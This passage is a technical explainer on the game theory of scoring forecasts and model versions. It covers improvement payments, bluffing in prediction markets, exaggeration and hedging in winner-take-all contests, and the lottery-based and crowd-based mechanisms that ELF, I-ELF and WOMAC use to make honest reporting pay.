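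Abernethy and Frongillo suggest giving vouchers to the first participants to encourage people who don't want to risk their own money. Suppose a builder has a voucher for a deposit of 1, the previous forecast is 0.60, and the builder believes the probability is 0.70. If any unused part of the voucher is worthless, the builder does best by using all of it and reporting 0.853, because the deposit costs the builder nothing. If the builder can keep the unused part as cash, the honest report of 0.70 is best.

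The sponsor's total payment is again the starting loss minus the final loss. If the loss has an upper limit, a sponsor can scale the payments to fit a fixed budget. Abernethy and Frongillo give the example of a firm that compresses a stream of data and pays one dollar for each bit it stores. Better probabilities give shorter codes, so the firm's storage cost is a log loss. If the firm pays participants the full value of their improvements, it keeps none of the savings, but it loses nothing from bad updates, because the participants who made them cover the extra cost. If it pays half the value, it keeps half the savings and bears half the extra cost from bad updates.

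### One builder, several versions

So far we have assumed that each version has a different builder. In practice, one team often builds several versions, so its version 2 is measured against its own version 1. The derivation below follows from the definitions and does not come from a published paper.

Let q₀ be the report of an older version that the team inherited. If evaluators score both new versions on the same outcome, the team's total payment is

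[L(q₀, x) − L(q₁, x)] + [L(q₁, x) − L(q₂, x)] = L(q₀, x) − L(q₂, x)

Version 1's report does not affect the team's total pay, so the team has no financial reason to make that report honest, though it still has one to make version 2's report honest.

Evaluators often score each release on new questions instead. Let x₁ be the outcome that follows version 1, and let x₂ be the outcome that follows version 2. The total is then

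[L(q₀, x₁) − L(q₁, x₁)] + [L(q₁, x₂) − L(q₂, x₂)]

Version 1's loss now counts against the team on one outcome and in its favour on another. If the team believes the probability is p both times, the two expected losses cancel, so the team expects the same total whatever probability version 1 reports.

Learning more between the releases doesn't restore the incentive. The team's belief may move up or down before version 2, but its expected value is still p. The expected loss of a fixed report is linear in the belief, so only that expected value matters.

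Now multiply the payment for version 2 by a weight w. The part of the expected total that depends on version 1's report becomes

−(1 − w) × E(q₁; p)

If w is below 1, an honest version 1 is again best, but the incentive is only 1 − w times its normal strength. If w is above 1, the team wants version 1 to have the highest possible expected loss. The table assumes an inherited report of 0.50, a belief of 0.70 and an honest version 2.

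| Version 1 reports | Expected payment for version 1 | Expected payment for version 2 | Total, w = 1 | Total, w = 0.9 | Total, w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0823 | 0 | 0.0823 | 0.0823 | 0.0823 |
| 0.60 | 0.0607 | 0.0216 | 0.0823 | 0.0801 | 0.0844 |
| 0.10 | −0.9503 | 1.0326 | 0.0823 | −0.0210 | 0.1855 |

The weight can differ from 1 unintentionally. A team with a 90% chance of still being in charge at the next release faces a weight of 0.9. If evaluators add up payments over 100 questions for version 1 and 200 for version 2, the weight is 2. Averaging the payments within each release instead would remove the effect of the different question counts.

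When w is 1, even a slight dislike of risk determines what the team does. If outcomes are independent, honestly reporting 0.70 in version 1 gives the total a standard deviation of 0.388 per question. The team can lower this to 0.275 by reporting 0.604 in version 1, halfway from 0.50 to 0.70 in log-odds, and 0.70 in version 2. A cautious team that believed 0.70 all along would therefore first release a forecast very close to version 1's 0.60. Evaluators would struggle to notice because they would need about 690 days of data to tell the two versions apart.

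Changing probabilities make matters worse. Suppose the team believes 0.70 now but expects a wetter season, with a 0.75 chance of rain, by the time of version 2. With w = 1, the team gains by understating the chance of rain in version 1, because a dry forecast will be easier to beat later. Reporting 0.10 instead of 0.70 raises its expected total by 0.152, and lower reports raise it further without limit. If p′ is the later probability, discounting makes the best report

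(p − w p′) / (1 − w)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With w = 0.9 the team would report 0.25, and with w = 0.5 it would report 0.65. A light discount therefore gives little protection if the team can foresee even a small change.

Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect. If a factory's target for next year depends on its output this year, the manager has a reason to hold back. The improvement payment differs because holding back also reduces what the team is paid for version 1. With equal weights, that loss exactly offsets the gain from showing a larger improvement in the next version.

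Evaluators can solve the problem by comparing every version with a fixed baseline, q₀, on that version's own new outcomes. Version 1 then no longer affects the payment for version 2, so the team should forecast honestly in each version. However, the sponsor pays for the same improvement repeatedly. A team that releases an honest forecast of 0.70 twice expects a total payment of 0.165 instead of 0.0823. The sponsor could halve the rate to offset this, but that would also halve the incentive.

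Abernethy and Frongillo sketch a way to pay in stages that has the same effect. The sponsor picks part of the remaining test data, freezes the predictions for it, and pays for every earlier update that affected those predictions. A team that made all the updates would receive the starting loss minus the final loss on each part, so its last prediction before each freeze should be honest.

### Misleading the next builder

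When one team owns every version and evaluators use a single set of outcomes, a false early report earns nothing. It can earn something if a rival acts in between and relies on it. Suppose Alice moves the forecast, then Bob does, then Alice again. Alice receives

[L(q₀, x) − L(q₁, x)] + [L(q₂, x) − L(q₃, x)]

where q₂ is Bob's report. By misleading Bob, she may lose money on her first move but make more by correcting him.

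Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, work out when such a bluff is profitable under log loss. In one example, Alice and Bob each see one coin, and the market forecasts whether both coins landed heads. With fair coins, the starting forecast is 0.25. If Alice sees tails, she knows the event is impossible. She can report 0 and gain 0.288, or pretend she saw heads by reporting 0.50 and lose 0.405.

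If Bob trusted Alice completely and saw heads, he would report 1. Alice would then correct the forecast to 0 and gain an infinite amount, so complete trust can't be an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player wants to change alone. Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium in a simplified game where Alice must either report honestly or act as if she saw heads. With fair coins, Alice bluffs a third of the time when she sees tails. After a report of 0.50, Bob reports only 0.75 if he has heads and 0 if he has tails. Alice's correction then earns 1.386 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.693. After subtracting the 0.405, she is left with 0.288, the same as she gets for honesty.

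Bluffing is attractive because the two coins together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. Knowing one coin lowers the expected log loss by 0.216, and then learning the other lowers it by another 0.347. The player who moves second earns more, so Alice wants to withhold her information until Bob has revealed his.

The opposite happens if the players' information overlaps. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a weather station that is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days, with independent errors, and the starting chance of rain is 0.50. One station's reading lowers the expected log loss by 0.193, but adding the other's lowers it by only another 0.126, so each player wants to move first. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that with information of this kind, profiting early from one's own signal matters more than waiting to exploit the combination.

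Chen and colleagues prove a general version of both results. If the players' signals are independent once the outcome is known, as with the weather stations, honest reporting is an equilibrium for any finite number of players and moves. It is the only equilibrium if each signal is informative and leads to a different belief. If the signals are independent before the outcome is known, as with the coins, and always add something to what the others know, honest reporting is not an equilibrium if any player moves more than once. Many real situations fit neither condition, and the paper doesn't cover them.

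*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) replaces the two special cases with a broader distinction. Signals are substitutes if each is worth less once you know the others, and complements if each is worth more. In forecasting rain, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky tend to be substitutes, while temperature and dew point tend to be complements because rain is likely when they are close together. Traders reveal their signals immediately in every equilibrium if all the signals are substitutes in a strong sense that the paper defines, and delay as long as possible if they are complements in a similarly strong sense. The paper extends these results to some models of machine-learning contests, including Abernethy and Frongillo's.

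A team that shares a leaderboard with rivals might therefore release honest early versions if everyone has similar data, and hold back if each team's data is more useful when combined with the others'. Choosing another proper loss won't generally stop teams from holding back. Whether signals are substitutes depends partly on the loss, but Chen and Waggoner show that there isn't always a loss that makes a given set of signals substitutes.

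The harm from bluffing may be temporary. In the three-move game, Alice's last report is honest and uses everything that both players know, so only the forecasts before it are misleading. But Chen and colleagues show that if the players can keep trading forever and their signals are independent, like the coins, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of trades. They propose discounting payments in later rounds, which makes waiting less profitable. With discounting, players may still bluff, but the expected divergence between the current forecast and the one that uses all the information shrinks exponentially.

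These results assume that traders are fully rational, want only to maximise expected profit and agree on how the signals relate to the outcome. The evidence from real prediction markets is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which traders manipulated prices successfully and several in which attempts to do so failed. Those markets matched buyers with sellers instead of using a scoring rule, so they are only indirect evidence about improvement payments.

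### Carrying credibility from one question to the next

Evaluators can also reward builders with influence. They give each forecaster a weight, combine the forecasts according to the weights, and update the weights after each outcome. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, ask how forecasters behave if they want to maximise their expected weight. After each question, the weight changes by a factor f that depends on the report and the outcome:

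new weight = f(q, x) × old weight

The old weight is already fixed, so the forecaster picks the report with the highest expected f. An honest report is therefore always a best response if and only if f is a proper score. One minus a small multiple of Brier loss is proper, but one minus a multiple of absolute error is not. The table gives the expected f for a builder who believes the probability of rain is 0.70.

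| Factor | Honest report of 0.70 | Report of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 0.4 × Brier loss | 0.916 | 0.880 |
| 1 − 0.4 × absolute error | 0.832 | 0.880 |
| Probability given to the outcome | 0.580 | 0.700 |

The last factor is the one that Bayes's rule uses to update the weights of competing models. It also equals one minus the absolute error, so it rewards extreme reports in the same way. Because the logarithm of this factor is minus the log loss, honest reporting maximises the expected logarithm of the weight. But a builder who wants to maximise the expected weight itself should claim certainty. Over ten independent rain questions, always reporting 1 gives an expected weight of 0.028 times the starting weight, compared with 0.004 for honest reporting, even though it leaves the builder with no weight about 97% of the time.

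Evaluators who prefer log loss can subtract a multiple of it from 1, as with Brier loss, but they must limit the reported probabilities so that the factor stays positive. If reports must lie between 0.001 and 0.999, the largest loss is 6.908, so the multiplier must be below about 0.145.

Proper factors also resist collusion in this model. A group's expected total weight is the sum of its members' expected weights, so the group can't raise it by agreeing to misreport. But Roughgarden and Schrijvers leave open what happens if forecasters care about their weight relative to others'.

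The choice of factor matters in practice. Roughgarden and Schrijvers report that in 2017 the polling website FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error and by whether the candidate leading in their polls won. In the paper's simulations, ten forecasters answered a long series of yes-or-no questions, and the combined forecast was scored by absolute error. After 200,000 questions, its loss was about 1.003 times that of the best forecaster with factors based on proper scores, and 1.14 times with the standard factor based on absolute error, which led forecasters to report only 0 or 1.

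If forecasters are naturally honest, a standard method that always predicts yes or no can keep its long-run loss to about twice the best forecaster's, even in the worst case. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under absolute error, no yes-or-no method can match that guarantee if its weighting rule gives forecasters an incentive to be honest. Their best such method guarantees a loss of at most about 3.41 times the best forecaster's. But when selfish forecasters exaggerate, the standard method's loss can be up to four times the best forecaster's.

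Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, combine payments for improvement with limits on influence based on credibility. Forecasters report one after another, and each has a budget that grows when their report lowers the log loss and shrinks when it raises it. A forecaster with a small budget can move the combined forecast only slightly. Someone who repeats the current forecast earns nothing, whereas copying the crowd can be profitable under the relative scores that Sempere and Lawsen criticised.

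A forecaster could still report honestly for a while to build up a budget and then use it to do damage. Because the budget can never fall below zero, the forecaster's total damage can't exceed their total improvements by more than the starting budget. The limit applies to each account, so someone with ten accounts can do ten times as much net damage.

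## When only the best-ranked version is rewarded

Many teams release a new version if it beats the old one on a test, rather than rewarding the size of the improvement. A builder who wants their version released then tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the forecasts that do this often differ from those with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose the test is a single day's weather. The old version gives rain a probability of 0.60, but the builder now believes the probability is 0.55. If the new version reports 0.55, it has the lower loss only if the day stays dry, so it wins with probability 0.45. If it reports anything above 0.60, it has the lower loss if it rains, so it wins with probability 0.55. On any single yes-or-no question, the same version wins under every strictly proper loss.

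A builder who has learned that the old version's probability of rain is too high therefore does best by reporting an even higher one. A report of 0.61 has an expected log loss of 0.696, compared with 0.693 for the old version and 0.688 for the honest report of 0.55. The evaluators then have a better than even chance of releasing a version that is worse than the one it replaces. With an improvement payment, the honest report would have been the best one that day.

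A version earns nothing if it trails and the full reward if it wins, whatever the margin, whereas a linear payment falls steadily as the loss grows. A builder can therefore accept a much larger loss in one outcome in exchange for a tiny advantage in another, without reducing the reward.

### A release rule over many days

With 100 independent days, the builder has a different reason to misreport. Suppose the old version says 0.60 every day, and the builder believes 0.55 every day and must choose one report for all of them. If a constant forecast is q and the observed frequency of rain is f, the average Brier loss is

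(q − f)² + f(1 − f)

so the forecast closer to the observed frequency wins. An honest 0.55 beats 0.60 if at most 57 days are wet, which has a probability of about 69%. A report of 0.599 wins if at most 59 days are wet, which has a probability of about 82%. The builder does best by releasing a version that is almost identical to the old one and keeping most of the new knowledge back.

Evaluators might try to prevent this by requiring a minimum fall in the average Brier loss, δ. A report q below 0.60 then qualifies if

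f ≤ (0.60 + q)/2 − δ / (2(0.60 − q))

The right side is largest when q = 0.60 − √δ. The builder's belief does not appear in this formula and affects only whether the builder aims below or above 0.60.

| Required fall in Brier loss | Best report | Chance of release | Chance if the report is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Just below 0.60 | 82% | 69% |
| 0.0025 | 0.55 | 54% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 18% | 7% |

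Honesty is best in the second row only because the evaluators happened to ask for exactly the improvement the builder expects. The builder understates the change if they ask for less and exaggerates it if they ask for more.

### Exaggerating to win

The same problem arises when several people compete for one prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 0.8.

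An honest forecaster can even have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a probability of 0.5. Alice correctly says 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses even though she is the best forecaster of the three. She can raise her chance of winning to one half by making a forecast more extreme than Bob's or Charlie's.

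Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this kind of contest in 2007. In their model, as Witkowski and colleagues describe it, two forecasters each receive a proper score plus a bonus for beating the other, and they typically report probabilities more extreme than their beliefs. If the forecaster who puts the probability at 0.8 knows that her rival will say 0.9, going just above 0.9 raises her expected Brier loss by about 0.01 and her chance of winning by 0.6. Any bonus worth more than about 0.017 in units of Brier loss therefore makes exaggerating worthwhile.

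Some contestants do this deliberately. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to forecast American college basketball games, which gave prizes to the top five. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both each team's chances and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues see two problems for an organiser who wants accurate forecasts. The winning entry does not contain the forecaster's real probabilities, and contestants put effort into predicting one another that they could have put into predicting the games.

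Paleka and colleagues warn that a model can improve its chance of topping a benchmark by committing to one scenario across correlated questions. Suppose 20 questions all resolve yes if a certain party wins an election and no if it loses, and the party has a 55% chance of winning. A model that forecasts 0.55 on every question has an expected Brier loss of 0.2475. A model that forecasts 1 on every question has a higher expected loss, 0.45, but gets a perfect score 55% of the time. Against ten equally good rivals that report their actual estimates, a model that does the same comes first about one time in eleven, while a model that forecasts 1 on every question comes first more than half the time.

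Exaggeration can help people who average the forecasts. Lichtendahl and two colleagues showed in 2013 that a simple average is more accurate with strategic forecasts than with honest ones, under one standard model of what forecasters know. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averages and can make use of honest reports. But evaluators who plan to deploy only the winning version get no benefit from averaging.

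### Hedging to protect a lead

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which honesty is not the best strategy even with many questions. It describes as folklore the belief, held by many organisers, that enough questions make honesty the best strategy. The statistician David Aldous expressed this belief in 2019, when he wrote that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'".

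In their model, each event has one of two equally likely probabilities, such as 0.30 and 0.70. One forecaster knows which probability applies to each event. The others know nothing about individual events, so they believe 0.50 every time. Swapping yes and no on the 0.30 events doesn't change the contest, so we can treat the informed forecaster's belief as 0.70 throughout. The forecaster with the lowest total Brier loss wins.

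With a single event and two forecasters, both claim certainty in equilibrium. An informed forecaster who believes the probability is 0.70 reports 1, while the uninformed one reports 0 or 1 with equal probability. The informed forecaster then wins 60% of the time. With two events, an informed forecaster who believes the probability of each is 0.60 never reports 0.60 in equilibrium. Three eighths of the time, they report 0.50 on both events. Otherwise they choose one event at random, claim certainty about it and report 0.50 on the other.

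Nobody has found the equilibrium for larger contests, but a simple comparison shows why the informed forecaster might hedge. Suppose all the uninformed forecasters honestly say 0.50. The forecast closer to the observed frequency wins, so 0.70 beats 0.50 if more than 60% of the events happen. A report of 0.60 needs only 55%. The informed forecaster is well ahead on average and can lose only through an unusually bad run, and a moderate report is safer in a bad run. With 21 events, the chances of winning are:

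| Informed forecaster's report | Chance of beating rivals who say 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85% |
| 0.60 | 93% |
| 0.51 | 97% |

Monroe and colleagues compare this to a game in which the leading team runs down the clock and the trailing team takes risky shots.

The theorem is about reporting the midpoint between the informed forecaster's belief and 0.50, which is 0.60 here. It applies even if the rivals are only approximately honest. Let ε be the largest root-mean-square gap between any forecaster's reports and beliefs. If ε is small enough, the informed forecaster wins strictly more often by reporting the midpoint than with any report within ε of their belief, so there is no equilibrium in which everyone stays within ε of honesty.

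The proof is geometric. With m events, a list of forecasts is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the outcomes are one of its corners. The total Brier loss is the squared distance between them, so the nearest point wins. Monroe and colleagues split the corners into two groups:

- If at least 60% of the events happen, the midpoint is closer to the corner than any rival is, so it wins.
- If at most 60% happen, the midpoint is closer to the corner than the honest report is, so it does at least as well as honesty would.

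The midpoint therefore never does worse than the honest report, and it wins in some cases where the honest report would lose.

The theorem requires at least 21 events and

ε < 1/2 − √(r(1 − r)) − 2/√m

where r is the midpoint. This is more demanding than it looks. For a belief of 0.70, the right side is negative until there are about 39,200 events, and it never exceeds 0.010. For a belief of 0.90 it becomes positive at about 2,300 events and never exceeds 0.042. Monroe and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a belief of 0.90 and 32 events, which their printed condition does not cover.

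The gain from hedging also becomes tiny as the number of events grows. Against rivals who report 0.50, moving from an honest 0.70 to 0.60 raises the chance of winning by 8 percentage points with 21 events, by 1.5 points with 101, and by about one in a million with 500. Hedging gives a better chance of winning with any number of events, so the folklore is strictly false, but as events are added, a builder who cares even slightly about low loss would soon prefer to report honestly.

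### Close rivals

Adding questions can restore approximate honesty if two forecasters are evenly matched. Monroe and colleagues prove this under three main conditions. The difference between the two total scores must have a smooth distribution and be uncertain enough, and each forecaster's chance of winning must stay roughly between 20% and 80%.

In a close contest, one question changes the chance of winning by only a small amount, and over that small range the chance is almost a straight line in the score. Suppose the line has slope β and the true chance never differs from it by more than e. A forecaster who misreports one probability by d loses βd² because the Brier score is proper, and can gain at most 2e because the line is not exact. As Monroe and colleagues show, it is therefore never worth misreporting by more than

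√(2e / β)

The largest worthwhile misreport is proportional to 1/√σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in total scores. Since σ grows with the square root of the number of questions, halving the misreport takes about 16 times as many questions.

These conditions can conflict. The theorem requires σ to be at least 4. The difference in Brier loss between versions 1 and 2 has a standard deviation of only 0.092 per day, so if the weather is the only source of uncertainty, σ reaches 4 after about 1,900 days. By then version 2's expected lead is 19, almost five standard deviations, and the contest is no longer close. Monroe and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a lasting difference in skill always shows up eventually, and they expect their result to apply to contests with a moderate number of questions.

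With more than two good forecasters, each has to beat the best score among all the others, which again rewards standing out. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that the chance of rain is 0.70 on each of 100 days. If they all report 0.70, they tie and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one reports 0.71 instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever it rains on at least 71 days, which has a probability of about 46%. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that in real contests, even the leading group exaggerates for this reason.

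They also conjecture that picking the lowest total loss may still select the best forecaster, despite the misreporting. If so, organisers who only want to know whom to hire might tolerate the misreporting. Organisers who also want honest probabilities could show less on the leaderboard during the contest, because the worst distortions come from entrants who know they are far ahead or far behind.

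### What carries over to log loss

Monroe and colleagues analyse only Brier loss and leave other rules, including log loss, to future work. The results for a single yes-or-no event also apply to log loss, because the same report always wins under both losses. The table of hedging chances for 21 events applies too, because the required numbers of events are the same as under Brier loss. Under log loss, a report of 0.70 beats 0.50 if more than 60.3% of the events happen, and a report of 0.60 beats 0.50 if more than 55.03% happen.

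Log loss gives more confident forecasters a stronger reason to hedge than Brier loss does. Suppose the informed forecaster believes 0.90 and reports it on each of 21 events. The chance of failing to beat rivals who report 0.50 is about 0.3% under Brier loss and 1.4% under log loss, because log loss penalizes each miss more heavily. These penalties should also discourage a trailing forecaster from claiming certainty on many questions, although milder exaggeration could still help.

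However, the general proofs do not carry over to log loss. The geometric argument fails because log loss is not a squared distance. The result for close rivals requires that no single question move the score by more than 1, but log loss is unbounded, so an extreme forecast can move it by any amount. Evaluators could restore a limit by clipping the probabilities, but someone would still have to work out the proof.

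### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest is strictly incentive compatible. If the rivals' reports are fixed and the only event is whether it rains, then under a deterministic rule a report always wins, never wins, wins only if it rains, or wins only if it stays dry. There are infinitely many possible reports but only four patterns, so many reports share a pattern. A builder who believes one of these probabilities does equally well by reporting another with the same pattern. Adding events increases the number of patterns, but it remains finite.

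Their solution is to choose the winner at random, with better odds for better forecasts. Each entrant's chance of winning must behave like a strictly proper score of that entrant's own report, and the chances must never be negative and must add up to 1.

If each version's score is 1 minus its Brier loss, divided by the total for all versions, builders can gain by misreporting their beliefs because the total depends on the outcome. Suppose version 1 forecasts a 0.60 chance of rain and the builder of version 2 believes the chance is 0.70. The total is lower on dry days, so points earned on those days count for more, and the builder does best by reporting about 0.62.

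The Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, adds and subtracts instead. With n entrants, the chance that entrant i wins is

1/n + (1/n) × (average Brier loss of the others − Brier loss of i)

Everyone starts with an equal chance. Brier loss lies between 0 and 1, so the bracket lies between −1 and 1, and each chance lies between 0 and 2/n. The brackets add up to zero across the entrants, so the chances add up to 1. As with a single improvement payment, an entrant's report can't change the other losses in the formula, so an entrant does best by reporting honestly.

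In the rain example, with only two entrants, version 2's chance of beating version 1 is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.16 − 0.09) = 0.535 if it rains

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.49) = 0.435 if it stays dry

With a 0.70 chance of rain, version 2 wins with probability 0.505 under ELF, compared with 0.70 if both versions reported honestly and the lower loss won. Under ELF, version 2 loses nearly all of that advantage so that honest reporting is worthwhile. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, with two forecasters and one event, and under mild technical conditions, any other incentive-compatible contest that sometimes favours the better forecaster more strongly than ELF does must favour the worse one in some other case.

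ELF also works if a builder thinks the rivals know more. Some earlier schemes did not, because they multiplied one forecaster's score by something that depended on the others' reports. Suppose a scheme multiplies your score by a rival's forecast, and you think the rival always says 1 before rain and 0 before a dry day. You then expect to earn nothing on dry days, so your best report is always 1. ELF avoids this because the rivals' losses are added separately. The builder's attitude to risk doesn't matter either, since there is only one prize and everyone prefers a higher chance of winning it.

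With several questions, ELF averages each entrant's chance of winning across them, which is equivalent to drawing one question at random and running the lottery on it. Honest reporting is then the best strategy even if the questions are related. But with n entrants, no entrant's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of ten forecasters wins at most 20% of the time, however many questions they answer.

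Log loss does not fit the formula. If version 2 gave rain a probability of 0.0001 and it rained, its log loss would be 9.21 and the formula would put its "chance" of winning at about −3.85. Rescaling can't fix this because log loss has no maximum. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest is smooth, strictly incentive-compatible and treats entrants alike, it cannot always give the forecaster with the lower expected log loss the better chance of winning.

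Evaluators could clip all reports to between 0.01 and 0.99 and divide the log loss by its new maximum, 4.605. The lottery would then work for beliefs within those limits. However, version 2's chance against version 1 would fall to about 0.502, because 4.605 is far larger than any loss either version ever has.

### One lottery per question

A second mechanism, I-ELF, uses many questions to reduce the role of luck. It runs a separate ELF lottery on each question, gives the winner one point, and awards the prize to whoever has the most points. More points always mean a better chance of the prize, so each builder tries to win every lottery and reports honestly. If the outcomes are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of questions grows.

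I-ELF can be slow to separate similar versions. Version 2 wins each day's point with probability 0.505, so after 100 days it has only about a 54% chance of beating version 1. It would have about an 84% chance if the version with the lower average Brier loss won. I-ELF needs about 120 times as many days to give version 2 the same chance.

The guarantee of honesty also requires the builder to think that one question's outcome, and the rivals' reports on it, reveal nothing about the other questions. Suppose 1,000 questions all depend on the same election, which a party has a 55% chance of winning, and one rival honestly reports 0.55 on all of them. A builder who also reports 0.55 wins the competition half the time. A builder who reports 0.65 wins most of the lotteries almost every time the party wins and almost never otherwise, and so wins the competition about 55% of the time. With so many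 lotteries on one event, their randomness has little effect on who wins the majority, so the builder again has an incentive to exaggerate.

I-ELF can also produce a full ranking by ordering entrants by points, and honest forecasting remains the best strategy as long as every entrant strictly prefers a higher place. Evaluators could rank successive versions this way if every version answered the same questions. But rerunning the lotteries with the same forecasts and outcomes could change the order.

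Frongillo and colleagues work out how many questions such contests need. They call a forecaster ε-optimal if their average squared distance from the true probabilities is within ε of the best entrant's. (The gap between versions 1 and 2 is 0.01.) The table applies their formulas to 100 entrants, ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of picking a forecaster who isn't ε-optimal. The question counts in the table are enough to keep the risk to 5%, but a real contest might need fewer.

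| Contest | Formula, with risk of failure δ | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total Brier loss, if everyone is honest | 2 ln(n/δ) / ε² | 1,520 |
| I-ELF, original bound | 2(n − 1)² ln(4(n − 1)/δ) / ε² | 17.6 million |
| I-ELF, improved bound | 5(n − 1) ln(4(n − 1)/δ) / ε² | 444,000 |

The improved bound comes from a better estimate of luck. In a large field, each entrant rarely wins a point, so the totals vary less than the original proof allowed. Frongillo and colleagues also show that the number of questions must grow at least as fast as n ln n. If one perfect forecaster competes against 99 hopeless ones, the perfect forecaster has only a 2% chance of winning each point, and each of the others has just under 1%. With a few dozen questions, one of the 99 is likely to have more points than the perfect forecaster by luck.

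These requirements far exceed the size of a real contest. Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest had 442 entrants, for which the improved bound is about 2.3 million questions. Frongillo and colleagues compare this kind of figure with the 2,278 forecasts in each entry. Even 2,278 overstates the number of questions that get scored, because it counts every possible pairing of the 68 teams, and a knockout tournament among them has only 67 games.

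### Accepting small misreports

Frongillo and colleagues reduce the number of questions by accepting approximate honesty. They choose the winner with "follow the regularised leader", a family of standard machine-learning algorithms that favour the leader without always picking it. In multiplicative weights, the main example in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, each entrant's chance of winning is proportional to

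exp(−η × total Brier loss)

where η is a positive number that the organisers choose. If η is very large, the lowest loss almost always wins. If η is close to zero, everyone has almost the same chance.

A single question changes an entrant's total loss by at most 1, so when η is small, the chance of winning is nearly linear in the loss on that question. Near-linearity is also why close rivals are approximately honest, but here the organisers create it, and it doesn't depend on who is ahead. In a large field, a builder who believes the probability is 0.70 does best by reporting about 0.709 if η is 0.1, and about 0.81 if η is 1.

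Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report further than a set distance from the builder's belief is dominated, meaning that some other report gives a better chance of winning whatever the rivals do. This is a stronger guarantee than showing that lying gains little. Organisers can therefore rely on approximate honesty without guessing what entrants think of one another.

A short calculation shows why this needs so few questions. Suppose the best forecaster beats each of the others by an average of ε per question. After m questions, the leader's weight is exp(ηmε) times each rival's. The chance that anyone else wins is then less than n × exp(−ηmε), which falls to δ after

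m = ln(n/δ) / (ηε)

questions. Choosing η about equal to ε makes this proportional to ln(n/δ)/ε². With 100 entrants, a 5% risk and both η and ε at 0.1, the result is 760 questions. A full guarantee needs more, because it has to allow for unlucky outcomes and small misreports. But the number still grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants, and Frongillo and colleagues prove that no contest can improve on that rate, even if everyone is honest.

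The mechanism also works for repeated selections, as when a team regularly decides which builder's version to use next. Suppose builders care about their chances of being picked in every round and never use dominated reports. Then, over T rounds, the total loss of the selected forecasts exceeds the total loss of the best builder's true beliefs by at most a multiple of √T. The average excess per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, even though builders may misreport in one round to improve their chances in later ones.

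### Scoring against the best of the crowd

Organisers have been reluctant to draw lots. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, write that to the best of their knowledge no meaningful competition has ever used I-ELF or the regularised leader, partly because both rely on randomness. WOMAC, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", is their deterministic alternative. It tries to remove the luck that makes gambling pay, and works roughly as follows:

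1. Set aside one forecaster and one question.
2. Use the outcomes of the other questions to find the most accurate of the remaining forecasters, for instance the top 5%.
3. Average those forecasters' probabilities on the question that was set aside.
4. Score the first forecaster by the squared distance from that average.
5. Repeat for every forecaster and question. The lowest total wins.

Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. A forecaster who sensibly said 0.06 has a Brier loss of 0.88. If the best forecasters in the crowd said 0.04, that forecaster's loss under WOMAC is 0.0004. In the rain example, if the crowd's average is 0.70, version 2 beats version 1 whether or not it rains.

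Srinivasan and colleagues support the idea with two theorems about simpler contests. The first shows that if organisers could score forecasters against the true probability, honesty would be each forecaster's best response to honest rivals. This requires the forecasters' errors to be independent and spread symmetrically around the truth, along with some other conditions. The second shows that, under similar conditions, scoring against a less noisy estimate of the truth gives the best forecaster a higher chance of winning. Neither theorem proves that honesty is best under WOMAC, where the target comes from other contestants' reports. WOMAC is also deterministic, so the impossibility theorem applies, and WOMAC can't make honesty strictly best against every possible set of rivals.

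The experiments test only whether WOMAC identifies skill. Srinivasan and colleagues used 50 questions answered by 1,683 people in a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and 58 questions answered by 304 people in a US government-funded forecasting programme. They repeatedly scored everyone on 5 to 40 questions and checked how well the scores predicted Brier loss on ten others. WOMAC scores predicted that loss better than ordinary Brier scores did in both datasets, though the advantage was smaller in the second. The exact share of top forecasters included in the average made little difference.

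These people all made their forecasts under other scoring rules, so we can't tell from the data how they would have behaved under WOMAC. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that forecasters would have little reason to guess what the crowd will say, because the mechanism chooses the crowd by its accuracy on real outcomes. That argument is weaker for a builder who knows something the best other forecasters don't. If the true chance of rain is 0.70 but the crowd's average is 0.62, version 1's report of 0.60 beats version 2's report of 0.70 every day.

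## Scoring against a stand-in for the outcome

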